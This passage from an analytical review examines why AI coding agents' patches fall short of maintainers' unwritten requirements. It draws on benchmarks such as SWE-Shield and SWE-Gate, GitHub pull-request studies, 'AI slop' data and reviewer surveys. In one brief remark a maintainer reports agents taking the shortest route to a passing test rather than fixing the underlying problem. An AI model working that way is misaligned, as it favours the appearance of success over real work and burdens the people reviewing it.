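They call the association negligible, which is slightly too strong. For the agent with the highest value, 36% of passing patches satisfied the constraints, compared with 24% of failing ones. That difference is not statistically significant in a sample of 242, but it went in the same direction for all three agents on the Verified variant, so passing the tests may be a weak sign of good design.

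The method also makes a low *V* more likely. Yu and colleagues write that they left neutral patches out of this analysis, but their published value matches the one calculated from the table above, which counts neutral patches under "Did not". Including patches to which no constraint applied probably weakens the measured relationship, as do the judge's mistakes. SWE-Shield also leaves out constraints that only describe a bug, so it mostly measures things that tests were never meant to cover. The finding still agrees with METR's first study, in which passing the tests did not help predict whether a patch had proper documentation or formatting.

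### When agents were told the constraints

Agents break many constraints even after being told about them, so missing information doesn't fully explain the violations. Yu and colleagues gave agents the constraints for each issue and told them to revise their original patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.15% to 30.80%, the largest improvement of any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 39.92% to 35.27%. No model got below 30%, and all except GPT-5 passed fewer tests after revising.

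Most of the violations remained even after the requirements were written down. In one example, the agent had to reuse the project's existing code for minimum and maximum values. It recognised this and added a call to that code, but did not make it the first choice, so the patch still used its own version in some cases.

Agents can have a violation rate of 30% while ignoring fewer than 30% of their instructions because small risks add up, as with FrontierCode's blockers. An agent with an independent 90% chance of following each of three constraints would break at least one on 27% of issues. Some of the remaining violations may also be mistakes by the judge, and changing a finished patch may be harder than following the constraints from the start.

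*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids two of these problems by giving the agent its constraint from the start and checking compliance with a test instead of a model judge. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also converts review comments into tests, but uses them to evaluate AI reviewers.

To build a SWE-Gate task, a language model takes a requirement from a real review, finds another project where it would make sense, and plants a bug there. One test checks that the agent has fixed the bug, and another checks the requirement. In one task, a function that exports data must raise an error when it meets an unsupported data type, and the requirement is that the error message name the type. There are 303 tasks from 75 Python projects. He and colleagues ran four models with and without the requirement in their instructions:

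| Model | Fixed the bug, not told | Fixed the bug, told | Fixes that met the requirement, not told | Fixes that met the requirement, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 54.6% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 66.7% | 54.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 61.7% | 50.7% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 9.2% | 20.8% | 46.4% |

Even when told about the requirement, the models broke it in 221 of their 644 successful fixes, or 34%. Misjudgement by a language model cannot explain these failures, so agents do have trouble following such requirements, at least while also fixing a bug. The models also fixed fewer bugs when given the extra requirement, though the difference for GPT-5.5 was tiny and each model attempted each task only once per condition.

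GPT-5.5 improved by 16 points, much more than any model in SWE-Shield. It is a newer model, and it had one testable requirement to follow instead of several conditional ones. The absolute rates may not carry over to everyday work, because every SWE-Gate task must have a plausible fix that breaks the requirement.

Some requirements were harder than others. GPT-5.5 complied in 82% of its successful fixes when it had to distinguish a missing value from an empty one, but in only 63% when it had to make a fix cover more than the reported case. The other two strong models met that second requirement in 46% and 54% of their successful fixes. Agents may therefore leave `parse_time` broken even when asked for a more general fix.

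### One reviewer's preference or a project rule

DesignHunter can turn a single suggestion into a constraint. Checking that the contributor adopted the suggestion doesn't show that the project has such a rule, because a contributor who wants a patch merged has good reason to accept a harmless preference. A developer quoted in *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) complained about reviewers who treat their personal taste as the whole company's.

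SWE-Shield leaves out simple style rules, which should remove many matters of taste. Its annotators checked whether each constraint was well supported, specific and relevant, but did not ask other maintainers whether they would insist on it, and maintainers might well disagree. In the Qt dispute over scope that Hirao and colleagues describe, a rule based on one reviewer's opinion would have contradicted the other's.

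A request that different reviewers make of different contributors is more likely to be a rule of the project than one made only once. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (2026) looks for design decisions that had already come up in earlier, independent sets of patches.

A language model can also add things the reviewer never wrote. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese property technology company that extracts rules from old reviews for an AI reviewer to apply. One reviewer had suggested setting a minimum and maximum number of items in a list. The extracted rule added an explanation about work that grows with the number of items. Two months later, the AI reviewer cited that explanation when it objected to a notification sent inside a loop, an issue that has little to do with the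 original suggestion.

Asada and colleagues traced 12 rules in detail and found 56 clauses that the AI reviewer had given as reasons for its comments. Only 2 were explicit in the original reviews, 38 added something to what a person had written, and 16 had no identifiable source. The additions may have been improvements, and in this example the company's records mark the AI reviewer's comment as fixed. But the model produced them, so they are poor evidence of what the company's reviewers require. DesignHunter has a stricter rule about sources, but it also relies on a model to write the conditions under which each option applies.

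The AI reviewer never cited 205 (44%) of the 464 extracted rules that had a chance to be used over 65 days. This does not prove that those rules were one-off preferences, because the relevant situation may not have come up or the AI reviewer may have failed to look up the rule.

Old reviews also leave out many requirements. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites research showing that reviewers do not often discuss design. Reviewers also have no need to mention conventions that every regular contributor already follows, so extraction will tend to miss them.

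Even a genuine rule may not be important enough to justify rejecting a patch. FrontierCode separates blockers from lesser faults, but SWE-Shield counts a patch as a violation if it breaks any constraint, so its violation rate does not estimate how many patches maintainers would reject.

### Whether the golden patches comply

Yu and colleagues found by manual inspection that some golden patches do not fully satisfy the constraints either, but they do not report how many. Golden patches should do well on constraints from their own reviews, since those mostly record changes that the contributor agreed to make. They are less certain to satisfy constraints from other reviews, because another reviewer may have asked for something different or the project's requirements may have changed.

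The best agent satisfied the constraints on 50% of the Pro issues, but it is hard to say how poor that result is without a figure for human patches. If the human-written golden patches satisfied them on 90%, agents would have a serious problem with design. If the golden patches managed only 55%, the constraints would be a poor guide to what maintainers accept. METR had maintainers review golden patches to get such a baseline, and they accepted only 68%. Yu and colleagues suggest assessing golden patches with their judge, which would supply the baseline for their constraints.

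Every reference solution in SWE-Gate meets its task's requirements because He and colleagues rejected any task without such a solution. So an agent could have fixed the bug and met the requirements in every task, but the reference solutions don't measure how often human contributors do both on their first attempt.

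## Records of rejected AI pull requests on GitHub

The maintainers in METR's study had to give a verdict on every patch they received, whereas maintainers on GitHub can merge or close an agent's pull request without comment, ask for changes, or leave it open for months. GitHub keeps a public record of all this, so researchers can study many more patches than any experiment could cover. But the record contains a reason for a rejection only if somebody wrote one.

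### The AIDev dataset

Most of this research uses a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. It lists 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) made in 116,211 repositories. Collection stopped on 1 August 2025, before the release of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the models in METR's review.

For most of these pull requests, AIDev holds only basic facts such as the title, description, dates and outcome. A smaller set of 33,596 also includes review comments, changed lines and a timeline of events. These come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. The studies of rejections that draw on AIDev use this smaller set.

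According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a pull request in AIDev is classed as an agent's work if a bot account opened it, the agent's software labelled it, or its commit data indicate a non-human author. A developer who copies an agent's code into an ordinary pull request leaves none of these traces, so some of the "human" pull requests used for comparison are probably partly AI-written.

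GitHub's records show whether a project merged a patch, how long that took, and who commented. They can't be used to measure how often reviewers refuse working code, because they don't include whether the patch would have passed a good set of tests.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from five AI coding agents. That average mostly reflects Codex, which opened 65% of the pull requests and had a merge rate of 82.6%. Projects merged 51% of those from the other four agents combined.

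The merge rate also depends on whether pull requests that are still open are counted. Projects had merged 2,139 of Copilot's pull requests, which is 43% of all those it opened. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the open ones and reports 55%.

### Five studies of why projects closed them

Five groups of researchers have read samples of rejected pull requests and assigned each one a main reason. Two of the groups looked only at bug fixes. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, started from 8,106 fixes. Projects had closed 26.1% of them without merging. The researchers spent about 100 hours examining the descriptions, code, comments and commits of 326 randomly sampled closed fixes, and identified 12 reasons. The most common was that another pull request had already solved the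 problem.

In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) report a much higher rejection rate of 46.41%, although they used the same records. They excluded Codex's pull requests because AIDev labels them only "codex", and they could not tell what the agent had contributed. They also excluded open pull requests. Projects had rejected 1,497 of the remaining 3,225 fixes. They read 306 of the rejected fixes and found 14 reasons for rejection. One reason, which benchmark tests would rarely reveal, was that the agent itself had failed, for example because its session ended before it finished the work. This happened in 23 cases.

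Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests across the five agents, covering all kinds of task, and 562 were still accessible. In the largest group, no human had meaningfully engaged with the pull request before it closed.

Nakashima and colleagues also covered all tasks. They read 654 rejected pull requests: 109 from each of the five agents, plus 109 from human developers as an added baseline.

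The earliest of the five studies, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), searched GitHub directly rather than using AIDev. The researchers looked for pull requests from February to April 2025 whose descriptions said that Claude Code had generated them. They matched 567 of these with 567 that the same people had written for the same projects without an agent. The projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. The researchers then looked for the reasons behind the 92 Claude Code rejections.

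The five lists of reasons overlap but use different names. The table sorts the reasons into common groups, with the number of pull requests after each. The counts for Nakashima and colleagues and some of those for Watanabe and colleagues come from published percentages.

| Study and sample | Code faults | Possible breaches of unwritten requirements | Process causes | No stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
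| Alam and colleagues, 326 fixes | 39%: failed tests 59, incorrect or incomplete 50, failed deployment 10, failed build 7 | 5%: refused after revision 16 | 45%: solved by another pull request 72, inactive 30, low priority or obsolete 26, review never finished 18 | 9%: no review 15, no explanation 13 |
| Abujadallah and colleagues, 306 fixes | 14%: failed CI 21, incorrect 17, incomplete 2, misunderstood task 2, breaking change 1 | 3%: wrong approach 8 | 25%: inactive 53, superseded 18, low priority 3, wrong repository 2, other 2 | 49%: 151 |
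| Ehsani and colleagues, 562 of all kinds | 24%: failed CI or tests 99, incorrect 19, incomplete 15 | 6%: unwanted feature 24, wrong description 7, licence problem 4 | 28%: duplicate 142, setup or trial only 13, wrong branch 2 | 41%: 228 |
| Nakashima and colleagues, 545 by agents | 1%: bug or broken compatibility 6 | 4%: too large 8, no added value 6, poor design 5, not in the project's interest 4, too complex 1 | 23%: another solution chosen 50, inactive 41, experiment 16, wrong location 10, other 11 | 69%: 376 |
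| Nakashima and colleagues, 109 by humans | 1%: bug or broken compatibility 1 | 8%: poor design 6, not in the project's interest 3 | 28%: another solution chosen 17, obsolete 6, inactive 3, other 5 | 62%: 68 |
| Watanabe and colleagues, 92 by Claude Code | 1%: bug or broken compatibility 1 | 9%: too large 3, poor design 2, other 3 | 24%: another solution chosen 11, opened only to run CI 5, obsolete 3, inactive 2, merge conflict 1 | 64%: 59 |

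The rows don't add up to 100% because a few cases fit none of the groups, such as those where the agent crashed. Some placements are debatable, because "wrong approach" could mean that the patch ignored a project's design rules or only that the team preferred a different approach.

### Why the studies disagree

The share of code faults ranges from 1% to 39% across the studies, mainly because the researchers treated failed tests differently. Nakashima and colleagues extended Watanabe and colleagues' list of reasons, but neither list includes failed tests or builds. If a patch failed CI and a maintainer closed it without comment, both groups would normally have recorded that no reason was given, while Ehsani and colleagues would probably have counted it as a code fault.

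The two studies of bug fixes differ almost as much on the share of rejected pull requests with no explanation, at 9% and 49%, even though their samples come from overlapping sets of pull requests. Leaving out Codex cannot explain this gap, because Nakashima and colleagues found that rejected Codex pull requests lacked an explanation more often than average. Alam and colleagues seem to have been readier to infer a reason. For instance, they followed links to related issues to find out whether another pull request had solved the problem. This method is sensible, but it identifies a likely cause rather than a reason that a maintainer gave.

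In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. They attributed 36% of 353 rejections to clear failures by the agent and 31% to workflow causes such as duplicates and inactivity. They found no visible reason for the other 33%.

Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity, and it accounts for 35 of the 41 inactive agent pull requests that Nakashima and colleagues found. A pull request could therefore be counted as rejected only because the maintainer was away that week.

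### Seven reasons found only among agents

Nakashima and colleagues report that seven of their categories occurred only among agent pull requests:

- too large to review
- no added value
- more complex than necessary
- no confidence in AI-generated code
- an agent's lack of access to information it needed
- a decision to defer the change
- comments too ambiguous to classify

One project owner labelled a Claude Code contribution "SLOP" and promised to shame others like it. In another case, the contributor apologised for the size of the pull request and closed it to split it up.

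The last category on the list describes the researchers' uncertainty rather than a way for a patch to fail. The others are rare. Eight of the 545 agent pull requests (1.5%) were too large. If human pull requests had the same rate, a sample of 109 would still contain none about one time in five. Distrust of AI code occurred once in 545, so its absence from the human sample is almost no evidence of a difference. Nakashima and colleagues caution that the groups are too small for strong claims.

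Maintainers also gave no reason for 62% of the human rejections, so silence is not specific to agent patches. Where they did give a reason, they criticised design more often in human patches (six of 109) than in agent patches (five of 545). Reviewers may explain design problems more readily to a person who might learn from the explanation, so this difference is not good evidence that agents are better designers.

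### Where the unwritten requirements went

Possible breaches of unwritten requirements account for less than a tenth of rejections in every row of the table. METR's maintainers, by contrast, rejected many test-passing patches for poor code quality.

This is partly because METR asked its maintainers for a reason and GitHub doesn't. If a maintainer closes a pull request over 400 unnecessary lines without saying why, the records show only that it was closed. METR's maintainers also mostly saw patches that had passed the tests, while many of the rejected pull requests on GitHub had failed tests or duplicated other work, so nobody had reason to look at their naming or structure.

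A third explanation is that projects often repair such breaches and then merge the patch. Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests had changed after the first submission. Of those revised, 47.7% needed bug fixes, but 29.0% needed documentation changes, 27.1% refactoring and 23.4% style changes, with some needing more than one kind of revision. Peralta and colleagues similarly observed that when reviewers got involved in agent pull requests that were later merged, the usual problems were missing tests, CI settings and local conventions, and less often the code's main function.

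A count of rejections therefore misses many breaches. They are easier to find in the revision history of merged pull requests, which a data set of merges and rejections lists only as merged.

The rejections include some clear cases. Watanabe and colleagues describe a maintainer who closed a pull request because it bypassed the project's own code for serialization, which converts data into a form that can be stored or sent. In another case, reviewers found that the project's existing visual themes could do the same job more simply. Both cases resemble Patch B's duplicate of `trim`, but on a larger scale.

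### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Since mid-2025, some maintainers have marked pull requests as "AI slop", a term for low-value AI output produced in bulk. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull request titles and labels with this or similar wording. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories.

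Before mid-2025, maintainers flagged at most a handful of each month's new pull requests. They flagged 13 of those opened in September 2025, 50 in October, 62 in January 2026 and a peak of 342 in May 2026. They flagged 327 from June and 335 from July, the last two months in the data.

Raskin and colleagues point out that some of this rise may come from the word "slop" becoming more popular. The data leave out any project that closed such pull requests without calling them slop, whether in 2024 or today, so the total is a minimum. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, account for 42% of the total, while half of the affected projects had fewer than five cases.

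Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests called slop, or 0.6%, and maintainers typically closed the rest within about six hours. These figures are weak evidence about agents in general, because maintainers are unlikely to call a patch slop if they want to merge it.

The median flagged pull request touches two files, the same as the median in Raskin and colleagues' baseline, a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools. Two thirds link to an existing issue, so most are at least presented as addressing something the project had already listed.

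The rejected AI pull requests consist mainly of new code. In 94.1% of them, more lines were added than removed, with a median of 33 added and 2 removed. Watanabe and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern among ordinary Claude Code pull requests, which typically added 48 lines and removed 7, compared with 24 and 8 for the same developers' own work. The extra lines could come from writing new helpers instead of finding existing ones. They could also come from writing more tests, which Claude Code did, so the totals alone don't show that the additions were unnecessary.

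Raskin and colleagues also recorded the reasons that maintainers gave, and some pull requests have more than one. The most common were a breach of the project's AI policy (141), changes that made no sense to the maintainer (122), code that looked AI-generated (117), changes with no apparent value (92) and a breach of the contribution guidelines (88). Incorrect fixes (64) and failed builds (42) were less common. The maintainers in this group who gave reasons therefore complained more about rules and relevance than about code that didn't work. Many of the AI policies concern how the author made the patch, for instance whether they disclosed the use of AI, and no test or reviewer could detect such a breach from the code.

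Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers gave no reason for rejecting 439 of the 1,779 pull requests that were still available. That is about a quarter, although the paper says most had no reason. Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439. Raskin and colleagues suggest that maintainers who have dealt with many such pull requests stop explaining, but a private discussion or a policy of not replying would leave the same record.

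### What a merge rate measures

A merge might be good evidence that a maintainer found a patch acceptable, even if a rejection is weak evidence about the patch's quality. However, several features of everyday work raise the merge rate on GitHub. Projects merged about 71% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's smaller set, while METR's maintainers accepted only about 40% of patches that had already passed the tests.

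Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and pull requests for some tasks are merged more often than others. Ehsani and colleagues found merge rates of 84% for documentation and 79% for changes to CI settings, but 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. An agent that mostly edits documentation can therefore have a higher merge rate than one that mostly fixes bugs, even if it is worse at both tasks.

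The way an agent works also determines which attempts leave a record. Copilot opens a pull request as part of working on an assigned issue, so its failed attempts remain visible. If a user reviews an agent's code privately and opens a pull request only when they like it, the bad attempts never enter the data. Comparing merge rates between agents is therefore risky, even for the same type of task.

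The person who submits a patch is often the one who accepts it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the submitter merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then merges it has accepted the patch in some sense, but others in the project may not have read it.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) compared the agent pull requests in AIDev with 174,567 human pull requests from the same projects and period. It separated agent pull requests that came from a bot account from those that came through a person's account. Among merged agent pull requests that came through a person's account, 79% had no comment or review from any person except the submitter, compared with 20% of merged human pull requests.

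The researchers found that, among people working without an agent, projects merged 78.4% of pull requests from those who had written none of the project's existing code, compared with 89.7% from those who had written most. Among people working with an agent, the newcomers had the higher rate, at 84.8% compared with about 73% for established contributors. Projects also merged the newcomers' pull requests within about four hours on average.

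Gao and colleagues suspect that the newcomers used agents for easy tasks, but they did not check. Many may also not have been newcomers. GitHub lets people merge only if they have write access to the project, which strangers don't get. A new employee, or a developer with a second account, would have access but no earlier code under that name. Gao and colleagues did not link accounts belonging to the same person.

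Even a recorded review may not involve a human. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counts reviews by AI tools and finds that 71% of agent pull requests had some review. Only AI tools had reviewed 58% of those, which leaves about 30% of all agent pull requests with a recorded human review. Someone may still have read the others without commenting. The records can also understate human involvement when a bot account carries out the merge. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined 54 such merges and found that a human had finished reviewing first in 33 of them.

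A project may merge code that differs from what the agent submitted. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged agent pull requests. In 28, the agent revised its work after feedback from a reviewer, and in another 28 a reviewer added commits to correct it. Together these make up 15% of the sample, whereas Watanabe and colleagues found that 45% of Claude Code pull requests had changed. The figures differ largely because Watanabe and colleagues counted any commit after the first, including those that a developer made before anyone else had looked at the code.

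By the same measure, 41.5% of the human pull requests also changed before merging. But a merge rate counts a patch that someone else completes as a full success, whereas a benchmark gives it no credit.

### A company that doubled its output

All of these problems concern the decision to merge. Another approach is to look at what happens to the code afterwards. If projects often merged unacceptable patches from agents, those patches should cause trouble later.

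He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. AI accounted for only part of the increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI raised output by 46%.

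The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose, but by less than the number of pull requests. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of METR's results, because developers would have had to undo many more of these patches if half of them had done serious and obvious damage.

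But most requirements that reviewers enforce are not of that kind. If the company had merged Patch B, nobody would revert it for duplicating `trim`, and if the copy later caused a bug, the records would show only an ordinary bug fix. A misleading name or a missing page of documentation would slow people down a little, without leading even to a bug fix.

Developers tend to repair a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it, especially when other code already depends on it. He and colleagues checked for this by looking at what developers did in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request. In that time, the developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers call this check coarse because they did not know which files each change touched, and because it would miss a repair by a colleague. Over the whole period,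 bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The data cannot show whether the extra fixes cleared a backlog of old bugs or repaired new AI-written code.

Barnett found that agents' merged patches in open-source projects needed more follow-up fixes than human ones. Almost nothing visible at the time of merging showed which patches would need fixing, so maintainers could not have known which to read more carefully. The agent that wrote the original patch also wrote about 70% of the fixes, so the repairs may take people little time.

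Reverts also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and fewer people at this company were reading the code. Other projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers at least 54,000 merged pull requests per quarter and reports that human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines have roughly halved since early 2024, even on pull requests with no trace of AI.

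The company's patches also probably face fewer unwritten requirements than patches to METR's projects. Its gains came mainly in repositories created since 2022, where output rose by 44% when developers adopted AI. In older repositories the estimated increase was 12%, which is not statistically significant. New code has fewer established conventions to break and fewer existing helpers to overlook. A company can also update most of the code that calls its own functions, while scikit-learn's maintainers cannot update their users' code.

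He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes miss many defects and do not measure maintainability, and they claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. A direct test of maintainability would measure how long other developers take to extend the code later. They cite one such controlled experiment, in which researchers detected no loss of maintainability when developers worked on code that other people had written with AI assistance. But the original writers had worked alongside the AI, which is closer supervision than most merged agent pull requests appear to receive.

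## What reviewers and maintainers report

GitHub's records often give no reason for a rejection, so some researchers have asked reviewers what they require. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Nearly four in five respondents had reviewed at least ten of these. Many of the requirements they described concern the person who submits the patch, so they can't be checked by reading the code.

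### The same change from a human and from an AI

Survey respondents rated how likely they would be to accept each of eight types of change from a human without asking for more explanation, and then did the same for an AI. They saw no patches and were told to assume that CI had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely", and the share who rated the AI version below the human one.

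| Type of change | Would accept from a human | Would accept from an AI | Rated the AI version lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Refactor with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% |
| Concurrency (code that runs several tasks at once) | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% |
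| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% |

Refactors had the largest drop, at almost 33 percentage points. Tests cover only some inputs, so a reviewer who accepts a refactor because CI passed trusts the author to have considered the rest.

The small drop for concurrency is misleading because few respondents would accept even a human's concurrency change without an explanation, which left the percentage little room to fall. Half of them still rated the AI version lower.

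The survey's design probably exaggerates these gaps. The question about human-written patches always came first, and the question about AI-written patches put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship alone. But the wording was the same for all eight types, so it doesn't readily explain why refactors fell so much further than cleanup.

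*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, reports further answers. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 19.4% of respondents would block a human's pull request and 43.9% would block an AI's. Respondents were also less inclined to treat test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI code than for human code. Reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough for 55.2% to approve an AI's change and for 28.5% to approve a human's.

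### Reviewability debt

Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on a reviewer when a pull request looks complete but leaves its purpose, scope, checking or future ownership unclear. Suppose Patch A, the one-line fix to `parse_date`, arrives with the description "Improves the robustness of date handling." The code is right, but the maintainer has to work out things the author could have explained in a few sentences: which dates used to fail, whether anyone tried the fix on text from a real spreadsheet, and whether the author left `parse_time` alone on purpose.

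Reviewability debt creates extra work during the review, while technical debt creates it later, when someone has to change code that is hard to change. Reviewability debt also differs from incorrectness, because an unfinished patch may be easy to review if its author explains what is missing.

Coding agents make this debt easier to create. Writing a clear description of a patch used to require some understanding of it, so the description was evidence that the author had thought about the change. An agent can now write a fluent description for someone who has never read the code. In the survey, 64.9% of respondents selected a vague or generic AI-generated description as a reason to postpone or skip reviewing an AI pull request, making it the most common answer. Very large changes and missing tests each got 51.0%.

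The researchers inferred the concept from recurring complaints and did not measure the debt in hours. One respondent described it as saving the author ten minutes and taking an hour of the reviewer's time, but this may not be typical.

### What reviewers ask of the contributor

More than half of the respondents (56.9%) want a clear description or statement of intent before they begin a detailed review of an AI pull request. Under the AI policy of Icechunk, an open-source data storage project, "This is what Claude came up with" is an unacceptable explanation, but contributors may write that an agent produced a first draft and that they reviewed it thoroughly and understand it well.

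Reviewers also want evidence that somebody checked the patch. For newcomers' AI pull requests, 81.2% of respondents said that testing evidence beyond "it works for me" would strongly influence them. For AI-written database changes, one respondent would require the database's plan for running the query, the size of the table used to test it, and a note on how to undo the change. Such a rule might have caught the slow query in Django's `Exists()` fix.

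Replies to comments matter about as much. A professional response to the first round of feedback would strongly influence 82.4% of respondents, while an active GitHub profile would influence only 23.4%. Reviewers do not accept it as a conversation when a contributor passes each comment to an agent and pastes back the answer. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the query engine Apache DataFusion, describes getting what look like unedited AI answers within minutes. He could give the same comments to an agent directly.

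Finally, 41.8% of respondents look for evidence before starting a review that a known human will maintain the code after the merge. Unclear ownership would lead 29.3% to pause the review of an AI pull request, twice the share who would pause for a human one. The Linux distribution Fedora addresses this in its *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025), which always treats the contributor as the author, fully accountable for whatever the tools produced.

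An agent could meet some of these requirements, for example by running better checks and reporting them honestly, but it cannot promise to be available next year when the code breaks. The experiments and benchmarks described so far, including METR's blind review, do not assess ownership, because they grade patches without a contributor who is responsible for them. A maintainer who wants to know who is responsible for a patch could still reject one that does well in all of those tests.

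### Apache DataFusion: 500 open pull requests

*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

Lamb writes that much AI-generated code is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. He says all three faults are common in human pull requests too. In DataFusion, such faults accumulated in the handling of subqueries (queries nested inside other queries). Several contributors each sent a patch that added a special case for one kind of query, and each patch led to new bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting such patches and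 are now working on a general design. A test for any one of those queries could pass while the overall approach got worse.

Lamb also describes two pull requests that improved greatly in review. One shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after Lamb asked the author to read the comments in the code and put them in their own words. The other went from more than 1,200 changed lines in the first version to 191 in the merged version. These examples show how much of a first draft can be unnecessary, and that removing it took several rounds of a maintainer's time. Lamb chose them to illustrate the value of requesting changes, so they do not show how often review works this well.

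Apache DataFusion has since changed its rules. It limits people without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. It does not accept contributions from fully autonomous agents, but it welcomes AI-assisted work that a person has supervised. Maintainers also close pull requests more readily when comments go unanswered.

GitHub now offers such a limit as a built-in setting, described in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. The limit is meant to encourage contributors to choose their best work, since they can have only a few pull requests open. GitHub acknowledges that a limit on one project doesn't stop an account from sending patches to hundreds of others. At DataFusion, the number of open pull requests was still rising in December,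 though it might have risen faster without the limit.

### SwiftTerm: patches that improved within a year

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, describes a better experience in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026). De Icaza estimates that about 80% of incoming pull requests involve AI. Early AI fixes were often plainly wrong or masked a deeper bug, but over the past year most have started to land "in the right ballpark". Users who once sent only a complaint now send a patch with it.

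Some of the early examples came from other people's copies of SwiftTerm, which de Icaza browsed out of curiosity. The owners had not submitted those fixes, so some of the improvement may come from comparing abandoned experiments with patches that somebody thought worth sending. Better models probably helped too. De Icaza still finds that agents tend to take the shortest way to a passing test without considering the whole library, and sometimes finishes a contributor's patch personally.

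The two maintainers also receive different kinds of contributions. De Icaza assumes that every pull request comes from a user who ran into a real problem. Lamb suspects that most of DataFusion's new pull requests come from short prompts by people with little stake in the project. An agent of the same quality would look much more useful to de Icaza than to Lamb, because its user has already chosen a problem worth solving.

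Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has seen a similar improvement, though in security reports rather than patches. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, notes that curl's lead developer complained in 2025 of being overwhelmed by AI slop. By April 2026 the slop reports had stopped, and curl was receiving more and more good ones, almost all made with AI.

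### The Linux Foundation survey

DataFusion's troubles may be typical of large projects. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers for *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026). Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI slop, and 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. According to the foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59% of all maintainers and 69% of those in large projects reported growing numbers of contributions.

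In large projects, 64% of maintainers said that reviews now take longer. Burnout was their most common concern, at 63%, while 60% were concerned about the quality of contributions. Carter writes in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a post for the foundation, that burnout has displaced code quality as the main concern, but a three-point difference in a survey this small could easily be chance.

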